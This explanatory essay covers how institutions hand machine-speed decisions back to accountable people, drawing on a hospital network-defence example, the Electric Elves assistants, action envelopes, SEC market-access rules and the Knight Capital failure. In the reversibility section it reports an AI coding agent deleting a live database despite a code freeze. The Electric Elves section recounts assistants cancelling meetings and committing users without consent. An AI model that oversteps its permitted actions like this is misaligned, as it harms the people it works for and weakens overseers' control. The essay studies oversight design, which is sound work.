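# Returning authority to accountable people in machine-speed decisions: design options and tradeoffs

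## What returning authority means, and the phases at which it can happen

A machine-speed decision is one that a machine makes and carries out faster than a person could notice, understand and respond to it. Such decisions are routine in securities trading, network defence, automated driving and air defence. Programs made about three-quarters of US stock trades in 2018, according to *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). Machine-speed decisions are also spreading to office work as companies hand tasks to AI agents, which are programs that work through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a company database. An institution that runs such machines still has to determine when a person makes the final decision, and which person. Authority returns at the point where a decision the machine could make alone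 passes to someone who can be held accountable for it.

In an invented case, a hospital runs a network-defence program that is authorised to disconnect any server from the network. At ten past three one morning, the program detects a burst of file changes on the server that holds the medication records, classifies the pattern as ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files to extort money) and isolates the server 40 milliseconds later. The changes came from a backup job that somebody had rescheduled. The wards work from paper until seven. At nine, the hospital's board asks the IT operations manager, who was asleep throughout the incident, to account for the outage.

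"Decision" is a loose word for what the program did. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines do not strictly decide or choose anything; they execute processes. The word does little harm as long as nobody concludes from it that the board could hold the program accountable.

### Authority, control and accountability

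Authority is the recognised power to decide what will be done, including the power to refuse or stop it. The manager has authority over the hospital's servers, and the hospital has lent some of it to the program. Control doesn't depend on recognition. Flemisch and colleagues define it as having enough influence on a situation for it to develop or stay the way the controlling party prefers. During those 40 milliseconds, the manager had authority but no control. A night technician who happens to know the administrator password has control without authority, because he can reconnect the server though nobody has allowed him to.

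An institution can specify in some detail the authority it has lent to a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides a program's authority into four sets: the data it may reach, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. It also distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, so that permission for one does not extend to the next. The hospital had combined all of these in a single setting. Even a careful list of permissions, however, does not establish who is accountable for granting them.

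The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, asked whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone, and found the word "accountability" used for almost any kind of good government. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, dismissal or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose consequences, but for Bovens it must be able to, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information.

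The narrow definition excludes transparency and administrative control, which institutions often offer in place of accountability. If the hospital published the program's complete log, it would help a forum do its work, but no particular body would have to read the log or ask about it. Administrative control uses orders, budgets and rules to steer people beforehand, without anyone having to explain their conduct. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, also distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people admire in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call the official to account. A system's designer can supply only the mechanism, though a conscientious manager may already have the virtue.

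An accountable person is a person or office that can be made to explain a decision to a body able to judge it, and that can face consequences from that body. Being present when the decision is made is not enough. Suppose the hospital responds to the outage by having an analyst watch the program every night, and the same thing happens again. When the board questions her at nine, she can explain that she was at her desk and that the alert reached her screen after the program had isolated the server. She can only read out the log to account for the isolation itself. The board cannot test her reasons for it because she had none, and a reprimand would only punish her for being on shift. On Bovens's definition an actor explains *its conduct*, and isolating the server was not part of the analyst's conduct.

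A person can answer for a decision they did not make. Bovens describes the ordinary practice in which a minister answers to parliament for things that officials did without the minister's knowledge. This works because the minister can demand an explanation from the officials and pass it on to parliament. The hospital's manager could do something similar if she had the means to find out why the program acted, and if she, or someone she can question, had chosen to let it isolate a medication server without asking. Making that choice was human conduct, and it took place weeks earlier, at human speed. Flemisch and colleagues make the same point with a drunk driver, who can neither see nor steer properly at the moment of the crash but is still to blame because he drank knowing that he would drive.

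### Six phases of a decision

If the conduct a person answers for can happen weeks before the event, an institution needs a way to specify where in the process that person acts. The standard starting point is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which proposes a scheme for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. Until then, engineers had mostly placed a whole system on one scale, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model splits the work into four stages, each with its own scale: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can therefore do nearly all of the analysis without selecting any decisions.

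An example from Wood and Rebera shows why the split matters. A security service uses an image-recognition system whose workings nobody can inspect, and the system flags an unarmed man as a threat. If the system only flags, a guard looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and nothing follows. If the same recognition system sits inside a weapon that selects and engages its own targets, the same mistake ends in an attack. The analysis is equally automatic, and equally wrong, in both. What differs is who chooses and who carries out. (Researchers have also compared how risky it is to automate each stage, which bears on where to place the person.)

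The four stages cover only the time during which the system is handling a case, but people also exercise authority before and after that. Flemisch and colleagues call authority exercised beforehand indirect control, in contrast to a driver's direct control of a car. In their military example, armies and governments write rules of engagement and train soldiers in them or build them into machines, and a court may assess the result after the fighting. Darapaneni and colleagues likewise place governance at design time, run time and review time. Adding one phase before the four stages and one after them gives six phases.

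| Phase | What happens in the hospital | What an accountable person can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before operation | Staff configure the program | Which servers it may isolate without asking |
| Gathering information | It reads network traffic and file changes | Which sources it must consult, such as the backup timetable |
| Analysis | It rates the pattern as ransomware | Whether the rating is right, if the program passes the case on |
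| Choosing | It selects isolation over an alarm | Yes or no to the isolation |
| Carrying out | It cuts the connection and keeps it cut | Whether to stop, take over or reconnect |
| Afterwards | The log remains; the wards recover | Whether to reverse, make amends or change the settings |

The phases differ greatly in length. In the hospital, the configuration took days, the program gathered, analysed, chose and cut the connection within 40 milliseconds, the carrying-out phase lasted until seven, and the review could take a month. What matters to a designer is the time budget, which is the time between the moment a person could be alerted and the moment harm can no longer be prevented. Suppose the first patient comes to harm twenty minutes after the server goes down, because a nurse cannot check a dose. Nobody could have stopped the isolation, but a person with the authority to reconnect the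 server, and enough information to do so safely, would have had twenty minutes to prevent the harm.

Time causes a different problem for decisions made before operation. The longer the gap between setting a rule and its use, and the more complicated the system in between, the less anyone can foresee what the rule will do. Flemisch and colleagues think that past some point most people would no longer call this control. In the backup job, a small example of this problem, whoever allowed the program to isolate servers may have reasoned well about the timetable as it stood that day.

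### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Laws, product descriptions and much of the research literature use a shorter vocabulary. A person is *in the loop* when the process cannot finish without them, and *on the loop* when the process runs by default while they watch and can step in. When the machine acts with no person contributing or watching at the time, people are *out of the loop*. (Engineers also use this last phrase for a supervisor who is formally in charge but has lost track of what the machine is doing, so it can name a design or a mishap.)

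Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, treat being in the loop and being on the loop as different in kind, according to the summary in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). The person in the loop is *constitutive*, since the process generates no output without their contribution. The person on the loop is *corrective*, since they stand outside the default chain of causes but can prevent, modify or override what it produces. A practical test is to imagine that the person is asleep. If the analyst is in the loop, the hospital's server stays connected, along with any real ransomware, whereas if the analyst is on the loop, the system takes the server offline.

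As specifications, though, the labels leave out most of what an institution needs to know, including the phase at which people act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes human-in-the-loop practice as people giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. People label data before the system operates but make decisions while it is running. A hospital could therefore claim a human in the loop whether its staff sorted old alerts into true and false months ago or approve every isolation as it comes up.

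Someone monitoring a system is on the loop by definition, but may lack the time or the connection needed to intervene. Wood and Rebera point out that no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading, and that an autonomous weapon may be operating beyond the range of its operator's connection.

The labels also don't show how much power the person has, which can vary widely among users who are all on the loop. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sorts interventions into six levels. In its warehouse examples, a user may hold back a single order until a storm has passed, or may enter a rule that certain goods no longer count as priority deliveries, which changes every later case.

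*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) comes clearly closer to a usable specification, particularly because it includes who should be involved. For AI agents, it covers the conditions for bringing in a person, who that person is, what kind of interaction takes place and through which channel. The conditions determine when the person is brought in, but not how long they have before an answer stops mattering, so a designer must still add that limit.

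Oversight can span several phases of a decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists duties that the EU's AI Act expects of overseers, including watching for anomalies, interpreting outputs, disregarding or overriding them, intervening, and reversing them. Watching is part of gathering information, and interpreting is part of analysis. Disregarding an output is a choice, intervening interrupts the carrying out of a decision, and reversing comes afterwards. The paper also lists guarding against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which can occur in any of these phases. One person may work in several phases at once. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides a diagnostic system's wrong reading of one scan and also reports the pattern of errors to people who can change the system. So it makes more sense to ask what authority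 someone has at each phase than where they stand relative to a loop.

### What a design trades, and how to measure it

An institution wants fast responses, good oversight, and clarity about who owns each decision. Putting a person into a machine-speed process affects all three, and improving one tends to worsen another. More time to think improves judgement but slows the response. A second reviewer may catch errors that the first one missed, but the board then has more difficulty determining who is responsible, because each reviewer relied on the other. These tradeoffs cannot be settled in general, but an institution can measure all three for its own system.

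Response speed is the time from the event that calls for action to the moment the action takes effect, including any wait for a person. The share of responses that arrive within the time budget is a more useful measure than the average, because harm tends to come from the slow cases, which an average can hide. For example, the mean can be two minutes even if one alert in fifty waits an hour.

Quality of oversight is harder to measure, and overall accuracy is a misleading guide to it. Flemisch and colleagues borrow from signal detection theory, which sorts responses into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's program proposes 200 isolations, of which 20 are mistaken. An analyst objects to 12 of the mistaken ones and 9 of the 180 sound ones, so her hit rate is 12/20, or 60%, and her false-alarm rate is 9/180, or 5%. She is right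 in 183 of the 200 cases, or 91.5%. Her colleague, who approves everything, is right in 180, or 90%. Their overall accuracy is nearly the same, although he has caught none of the errors.

The usual single measure is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. It shows how well someone tells good proposals from bad ones, separately from how readily they object. The analyst scores about 1.9, while someone who objects at random scores zero however often they object.

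All of this requires knowing which isolations were mistaken, but Flemisch and colleagues stress that people can often judge an action correct only in hindsight. Sometimes even hindsight does not help. If the analyst blocks an isolation and no attack follows, the isolation may still have been right, because the attacker may have given up. An institution can get round this by mixing in test cases whose right answer it already knows, provided staff do not learn to spot them.

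The owner of a decision is whoever must answer for it, who may not be the person who made it. Ownership is usually threatened by what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people work on a policy, and they change posts so often, that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. The hospital's outage had at least five contributors: the company that built the detector, the engineer who installed it, the colleague who moved the backup, the manager, and the board that approved the purchase. Bovens describes four ways a forum can still assign responsibility. It can hold the organisation responsible as a body, call the top official to answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. If an institution has not said beforehand which of these applies, the forum has to choose after something has gone wrong.

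A simple test is to give two people the records of a sample of past decisions in which they had no part, and ask each to name who must answer for each decision and to which forum. How often they agree and how often the person they name accepts the role are both fair measures of clarity. An auditor can then check each decision against the elements of Bovens's definition: an actor and a forum, an obligation, an explanation, conduct that belongs to the actor, questions, judgement, and possible consequences. On the morning after the outage, the hospital had most of these elements: a manager, her duty to appear, and a board with the power to question and dismiss her. But nobody could explain why the program was allowed to take that server down.

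## Choosing the phase: time available, cost of waiting and reversibility

Before letting the program isolate the medication server on its own, someone at the hospital needed to work out whether a person could have made that decision in time. A person can exercise authority at a given phase only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time until the harm can no longer be prevented.

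The right-hand side is the time budget. The left-hand side should be a slow response time, such as the time within which 95 out of 100 people finish in a drill. The drill must time everything in the sum, including how long people need to understand the situation as well as how fast they press a button.

The invented figures below apply the inequality to three processes.

| | Cancelling a faulty share order | Steering an automated car past a closed lane | Refusing a supplier payment prepared by an AI agent |
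|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 s | 1 s | 60 min |
| Understand | 5 s | 4 s | 20 min |
| Decide | 2 s | 1 s | 10 min |
| Act | 1 s | 2 s | 1 min |
| Total | 9 s | 8 s | 91 min |
| Time budget | 50 ms | 10 s | 4 h |

The trader needs 180 times as long as the market allows, a gap too large for training or better screens to close. People therefore have to exercise authority over single orders before operation, by setting the limits within which the program may trade. They may have more time to stop the program altogether. If the losses build up over ten minutes, a person who needs nine seconds to respond can prevent most of them.

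The driver has two seconds to spare on these figures, but measured response times vary so much between drivers that some would respond too late. The designer can help drivers understand the situation faster, for example by showing which lane is closed, or give drivers more time by warning them earlier. Earlier warnings rely on less certain information, so more of them are false alarms.

The finance officer has hours to spare, and most of the 91 minutes pass before she sees the message. But she may be on leave, and the inequality applies only if somebody answers. An institution that relies on asking people therefore also needs a plan for when nobody responds.

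### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked on this problem with Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of their research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant. The assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. An assistant often had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better, but might not reply while colleagues were waiting.

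The first version learned from examples. For each one, it recorded a dozen features of the situation and what the user wanted done, and asked the user whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From this it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. Early tests went well, but an assistant that had to ask the user would wait indefinitely for a reply, which kept everyone at the meeting waiting too.

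The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted on its own. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, and a fourth volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give.

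The fixed five-minute limit did not suit how quickly people replied. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes for a user at a workstation and an hour for a user with a handheld device. If replies arrive at a constant rate, 63% of workstation replies would arrive within the limit but only 8% of handheld replies would, so the system would almost always stop waiting before users away from their desks replied.

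Scerri and colleagues proposed replacing a single rule with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that sets who holds the decision and for how long. They write H(5)A for a strategy that gives the human five minutes and then returns the decision to the agent. A sequence can also include a step, written D, that changes the circumstances to allow more time, such as moving the meeting back by 15 minutes. The hospital's program could do something similar by making a suspect server read-only for two minutes, which would halt any encryption while still letting nurses look up doses. In Scerri and colleagues' model, extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high, because someone who is unlikely to answer will probably not use the added minutes and someone who answers quickly does not need them.

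The best sequence depends partly on whether the user is likely to reply in time. In the model, when the meeting was small and the user was in the office, asking and then acting scored 41.9, compared with 14.8 for acting alone and −277 for asking with no time limit. When the meeting was large and the user was away from the department, asking and then acting scored 14.6, the same as acting alone, because the user was unlikely to reply before the cost of waiting grew too large.

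The rebuilt assistants chose their sequences with a Markov decision process, a planning method that weighs how likely and how bad each outcome is, several steps ahead. The process penalized each delay more than the last, and a fourth too heavily for the assistants to choose it, which stopped them from postponing endlessly. Users could also set their own rules, such as forbidding the assistant to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting.

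Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes without asking. The assistants never repeated the four kinds of blunder, and their remaining mistakes were mostly asking a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the designers were among the users, there was no comparison group, and a badly timed research meeting does little harm. Some people began arriving early in case their assistant decided they were late. *Electric Elves*, a retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), draws lessons about privacy and office norms as well as autonomy.

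Some institutions can use a simpler method. Choosing a speaker for the research meeting involved much the same downsides and pattern of replies each week, so the designers replaced the planner with three lines of code that sent a question to a person and then acted at a set time. In a test on past auctions, the two methods closed the bidding within hours of each other.

### Working out the deadline

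Suppose the hospital's program now prompts the on-call technician for a decision before it isolates a server, and isolates it anyway if she has not answered by a deadline. Let λ be the rate at which replies arrive, so that the mean reply time is 1/λ. Let Δ be how much more her decision is worth, on average, than the program's, and let W(t) be the loss from waiting until time t.

If she has not replied by time t, waiting one more second brings a reply with a probability of about λ, and that reply is worth Δ more than what the program would do. The expected gain from the extra second is therefore λΔ. The expected loss is W′(t), the rate at which the waiting cost is rising at that moment. Waiting pays as long as

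λΔ > W′(t).

If the cost rises faster and faster, the best deadline T is the moment at which W′(T) = λΔ.

The same condition follows from the formula that Scerri and colleagues give for asking and then acting. With constant quality Q for each decision-maker, the expected value of a deadline T is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λe^(−λt) [Q_person − W(t)] dt + e^(−λT) [Q_machine − W(T)].

The integral covers replies that arrive before the deadline, and the last term covers cases where none does. Differentiating with respect to T gives e^(−λT) [λΔ − W′(T)], which is zero at the deadline just described. The two terms containing W(T) cancel, so the loss already incurred by waiting doesn't affect whether to wait longer.

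This invented example measures value in hours of disrupted ward work. The technician takes 60 seconds to reply on average, so λ = 1/60. Her decision saves six hours more than the program's (Δ = 6). Waiting t seconds adds W(t) = 0.0005t² hours of disruption, which grows at an increasing rate because malware spreads faster as it infects more machines. Then λΔ = 0.1 and W′(t) = 0.001t, which are equal at T = 100 seconds. She answers 1 − e^(−100/60), or 81%, of requests by then.

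| Deadline | Requests answered in time | Average cost of waiting | Average net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is asked | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30 s | 39% | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 60 s | 63% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 100 s | 81% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 200 s | 96% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| None | 100% | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The gain changes slowly around its peak, so the hospital need not know its figures exactly. A deadline of 60 or 200 seconds still gives about nine-tenths of the maximum gain. But when the technician stays silent for the full 100 seconds, the hospital loses five hours' worth of work and gets the program's decision anyway. A board that sees only those incidents might conclude that asking was a mistake, even though asking gives a better result on average across all incidents.

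How the harm from waiting grows over time matters as much as its size. If the harm grows at a steady rate and replies arrive at a steady rate, the case for waiting never changes, so a wait worth starting is worth continuing indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues conclude from their analysis that, under those conditions, an agent that has handed over a decision should never take it back. If waiting does no harm until a point when harm becomes unavoidable, the best deadline is the last moment at which the program can still act. The time-budget inequality describes this second case.

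An institution should check the example's assumptions. One is that the technician is as likely to answer in the next second after a long silence as after a short one. In practice, a long silence suggests that she is asleep or has no signal. If one request in five reaches somebody who will never answer, the best deadline falls from 100 seconds to about 60. Keeping the old deadline would reduce the average gain from 1.9 to 1.5. Replies also slow down when requests queue, and each request interrupts someone, so the hospital should weigh the interruption against the expected gain before deciding to ask.

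Another assumption is that a person decides better than the machine. Estimating Δ requires comparing the two on the same cases, but *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, reports that only a relatively small subset of those experiments tested the AI on its own. The hospital can make the comparison by giving its technicians and the program the same old cases with known outcomes. If the program does as well as the technicians, Δ is zero and waiting for a person gains nothing.

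Haste can also reduce Δ, the value of a technician's judgement. If she knows that the program will act after 100 seconds, she may skip a check that she would otherwise have made. With that deadline, the hospital gains 0.81Δ − 1.79 on average by asking her. If haste cuts Δ from 6 to 4, the hospital gains about 1.5, compared with the 2.4 it would have gained with no deadline. In this example, the deadline is worthwhile only if Δ stays above about 5.2. The hospital should therefore measure its technicians' decisions under the deadline it intends to use, not in a quiet test room. If pressure makes their decisions worse than the program's, asking them can only reduce the hospital's average result, and they should exercise their authority at some other phase.

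The equations of Scerri and colleagues allow quality to change over time, since a person may think longer or learn more. The simple rule can then mislead, because it covers only the next second. If an answer would be worthless after five seconds but excellent after fifty, for example, the benefit of waiting through the early seconds appears only later. The designer has to calculate the value of a range of deadlines and pick the best.

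### Reversibility and the other criteria

Often nobody can put a number on Δ or draw the curve of W(t), and even a good estimate of both leaves out whether a mistake can be undone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for deciding how far a security program may act alone:

- *Consequence* is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- *Reversibility* is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action.
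- *Time-criticality* compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
- *Verifiability* is whether there is a check on the action that does not depend on the program that took it.
- *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker can shape the information on which the program acts.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of these because it limits the harm an error does. In a 2025 incident described in the article, for example, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions declaring a code freeze, but the company recovered its data from a stored snapshot.

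Verifiability is harder to assess when one AI model checks another, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Ghanem suggests comparing how often the checker misses the first model's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. A ratio near one suggests that the two models fail independently. If the ratio is well above one, the checker adds much less protection than its general accuracy would imply.

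Ghanem's examples include blocking a network address for a limited time and isolating a working server with no automatic way to reconnect it. When applied to the hospital, with some invented details, the criteria give different answers for the two actions.

| Criterion | Blocking an outside address for 15 minutes | Isolating the medication server, with no tested way to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Some legitimate users lose access briefly | Wards lose the medication records |
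| Reversibility | The block expires by itself | Staff must reconnect the server by hand |
| Time-criticality | The attack outruns any review | Varies with the attack |
| Verifiability | Staff can check the count of failed logins | Staff can check the backup timetable |
| Adversarial exposure | An attacker can fake an address | An attacker can imitate ransomware |
| Who decides | The program, within limits set by a named person, who can veto and reviews a sample afterwards | A person, before anything happens |

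Blocking and isolation differ mostly in reversibility and consequence. A wrong block corrects itself within 15 minutes, whereas a wrong isolation lasts until somebody notices and repairs it. In both cases an attacker can shape the inputs and staff have something to check, so those criteria don't separate the two actions.

Approval only makes sense if a person has time to review the case, and a real ransomware attack may not leave enough time. Ghanem argues that when a decision is needed before a person can finish the review, the institution must either let the program act within pre-set limits or not automate the action at all. Both options are bad for a medication server that nobody can restore quickly.

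The solution is to make the action reversible. If engineers build and test automatic restoration, Ghanem would allow the program to isolate even a working server within such limits. An institution can buy some reversibility, and this gives a person more time to decide, because the deadline becomes the point when the temporary outage turns harmful instead of the moment the cable is cut. Spending on reversibility may do more good than spending on faster alerts, which would save the technician only some seconds.

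Attackers also complicate the deadline worked out above. An attacker who learns that the program acts alone after 100 seconds can strike when the technician is probably asleep, or flood her with false alarms to slow her replies. She will then take longer to reply than she did when her reply times were measured on ordinary nights. If an attacker would want to trigger the fallback action, it has to be safe even if it happens every time.

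Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so there is no evidence yet that institutions using the five criteria have fewer or milder accidents. It also lets each institution define "high" and "low", so two hospitals could rate the same action differently and both follow the rule. The more modest benefit is that a named person has to write the ratings down. With that record, the hospital's board would have had an answer when it asked why the program could take that server offline.

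### When the machine chooses as well as analyses

Even when a person has time to choose, the machine is faster and usually right, but relying on it has a drawback when it fails and somebody has to do the task by hand. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect: the more highly automated a system is, the more performance suffers when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The degree of automation (DOA) rises as a machine does more of the work within a stage or takes over later stages.

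Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that they published with a colleague in 2014. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated those ranks with people's performance. While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (a correlation of +0.51 across 16 studies, on a scale from −1 to +1). When it failed and people had to take over, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34 across nine studies). People who had worked with more automation also tended to understand the situation less well.

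The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only analyzed information with automation that also chose or recommended an action. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. One plausible explanation is that people stop keeping track of the situation when they receive a ready-made choice.

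The evidence behind the −0.90 is limited. The figure rests on at most four of the six experiments, because at least two reported no result for performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis also used ranks based on statistical significance, so it shows the direction of an effect but not its size in seconds or errors. Most of the participants were students.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, then either released the weapon itself or left the release to the pilot. Pilots who made the release decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people managed simulated air traffic with automation that sometimes missed a conflict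 between aircraft. Those with the lower degree of automation resolved the missed conflicts faster.

The main challenge to the degree-of-automation trade-off comes from Jamieson and Skraaning (2020). In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator and found no such trade-off. They had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that designers cannot deduce how people will perform in them from experiments on levels of automation.

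Wickens and colleagues raise several objections to the test. The most serious is that a valve failed to close while the automation, which helped operators run test procedures on a pressure-relief system, kept working. Operators with more help could therefore be expected to cope at least as well as those with less. The study also did not measure routine performance, and with only eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real difference. However, the operators' own ratings of how far out of touch they felt did fit the lumberjack effect.

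Wickens and colleagues are defending their own finding, but their objection about the valve seems right. It shows that the simulator study did not refute the effect, but it does not show that the effect holds in control rooms, and they accept that its relevance to real workplaces is still an open question. The evidence supports keeping a person in the choosing phase when there is time and that same person will have to take over if the machine fails. It gives little guidance for processes measured in milliseconds, which are too fast for anyone to make the choice.

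The importance of this effect depends on how often the program fails. Suppose that automating the choice saves one minute in each routine case but adds 50 minutes of disruption each time the program fails. Automation then saves time overall only if the program fails in fewer than one case in 51. The hospital can estimate the added disruption in drills by switching the program off without warning and timing how long two groups of technicians take to recover: those who have been choosing from its analysis and those who have been watching it choose.

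## Limits set by a named person before the system runs

A person who sets limits before the system runs decides about a whole class of actions, and the machine applies that decision to each case. Ghanem calls this an action envelope, in which an accountable person defines which actions a machine may take at speed and within what bounds.

### Defining and enforcing an envelope

The hospital's IT operations manager could set up an envelope for the network-defence program in four steps. She first picks a class of actions and defines it precisely enough for a computer to tell which actions belong to it. She then sets bounds on size, rate, target and duration. Engineers build those bounds into the network equipment that carries out the program's commands, so that it rejects any command that breaks them. Finally, she decides what happens to actions outside the envelope. Ghanem allows either holding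 an action for a person's approval or, if it cannot wait, forbidding the machine to take it.

With invented settings, her envelope might look like this.

| Part of the envelope | Setting |
|---|---|
| Class of actions | Isolating a computer that is rewriting files unusually fast |
| Target | Office workstations only |
| Size | One workstation per command |
| Rate | At most 12 in any hour, across the whole hospital |
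| Duration | 15 minutes, after which the network reconnects the machine |
| Outside the envelope | Servers wait for the on-call technician; medical devices are off limits |
| Owner | IT operations manager |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when somebody changes the backup timetable |

The rate and duration limits let the manager calculate the worst case before she signs and give the board that figure. Even if every isolation in an hour is a mistake, staff lose at most 12 × 15 minutes, or three hours, of workstation time.

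Ghanem would place an action inside an envelope if the institution can reverse it within a tolerable time. Disconnecting an office computer for fifteen minutes passes this test, but disconnecting the medication server fails because nobody can restore it quickly. An institution should also apply the test to an action's consequences, which can remain after the action is reversed. Reconnecting a server does not undo a wrong dose that a nurse gave while it was offline, and a trading firm that sells shares it bought by mistake may not get back the price it paid.

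The equipment that enforces the limits should be separate from the program and placed at the last point before an action takes effect. If the program keeps its own count of isolations, a fault in the program can also corrupt the count.

The machine loses almost no speed on commands within the envelope, because checking a command against stored bounds is a trivial calculation, but any command outside it has to wait for a person. Nobody looks at individual cases within the envelope as they happen, so the quality of oversight depends on how well the bounds separate harmful actions from harmless ones. The hospital can estimate this by replaying old incidents against the bounds. Ghanem predicts that, at high volumes, checking a sample of actions taken within an envelope will catch more errors than asking people to approve each one, but he presents this as a hypothesis that still needs an experiment.

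This option can make ownership very clear. In Ghanem's scheme, only people may change an envelope, and the institution records who made each widening. But the scheme also has a supervisor who adjusts envelopes within a policy set by a more senior owner. If the hospital adopts both roles, it should write down which of the two is accountable for the number 12.

### The market access rule

US securities regulation has required a version of this option since 2011. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange. The SEC's adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), requires controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. It also requires these controls to be under the broker or dealer's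 "direct and exclusive" control, so a broker cannot leave them to the customer whose orders they limit.

The thresholds apply to totals, both for each customer and for the firm. Before sending an order, the system has to check something like

current positions + orders already sent but not yet filled + new order ≤ threshold.

Suppose the threshold is $10 million, and the firm holds $7 million of shares and has $2 million of orders outstanding. A new order for $1.5 million would bring the total to $10.5 million, so the system rejects it. Counting outstanding orders matters because a fast program can send many orders before the first one is filled. The rule also requires checks on price, size and orders that look like duplicates.

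The rule lets the firm choose the amounts. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, SEC staff said in 2014 that choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment" and gave no further guidance on the figure. The firm must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule, so a named person is accountable for the automatic checks on each order.

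### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The case of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, shows why a limit needs to be connected to the machine. The account below comes from the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight used an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller orders for different exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had its own limit, a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg without it.

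In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a flag that had formerly switched Power Peg on. Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

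Once trading began, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending orders to the market long after those had been filled. In 45 minutes the router sent millions of orders, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short, and it lost over $460 million.

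One of Knight's limits kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. Another capped the account where the unwanted positions built up at $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing on the firm's main risk monitor, which was not connected to order entry. The monitor did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

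We can roughly estimate from the SEC's figures when a connected limit would have triggered. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion in 2,700 seconds, or about $2.5 million a second on average. The loss was about 7% of their value.

| Limit | At Knight | When it would have stopped the orders | Loss at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap of 9.5% | In place, but did not cover these orders | Never | $460 million |
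| Comparing orders sent with orders received | Missing | At the first surplus order | Almost none |
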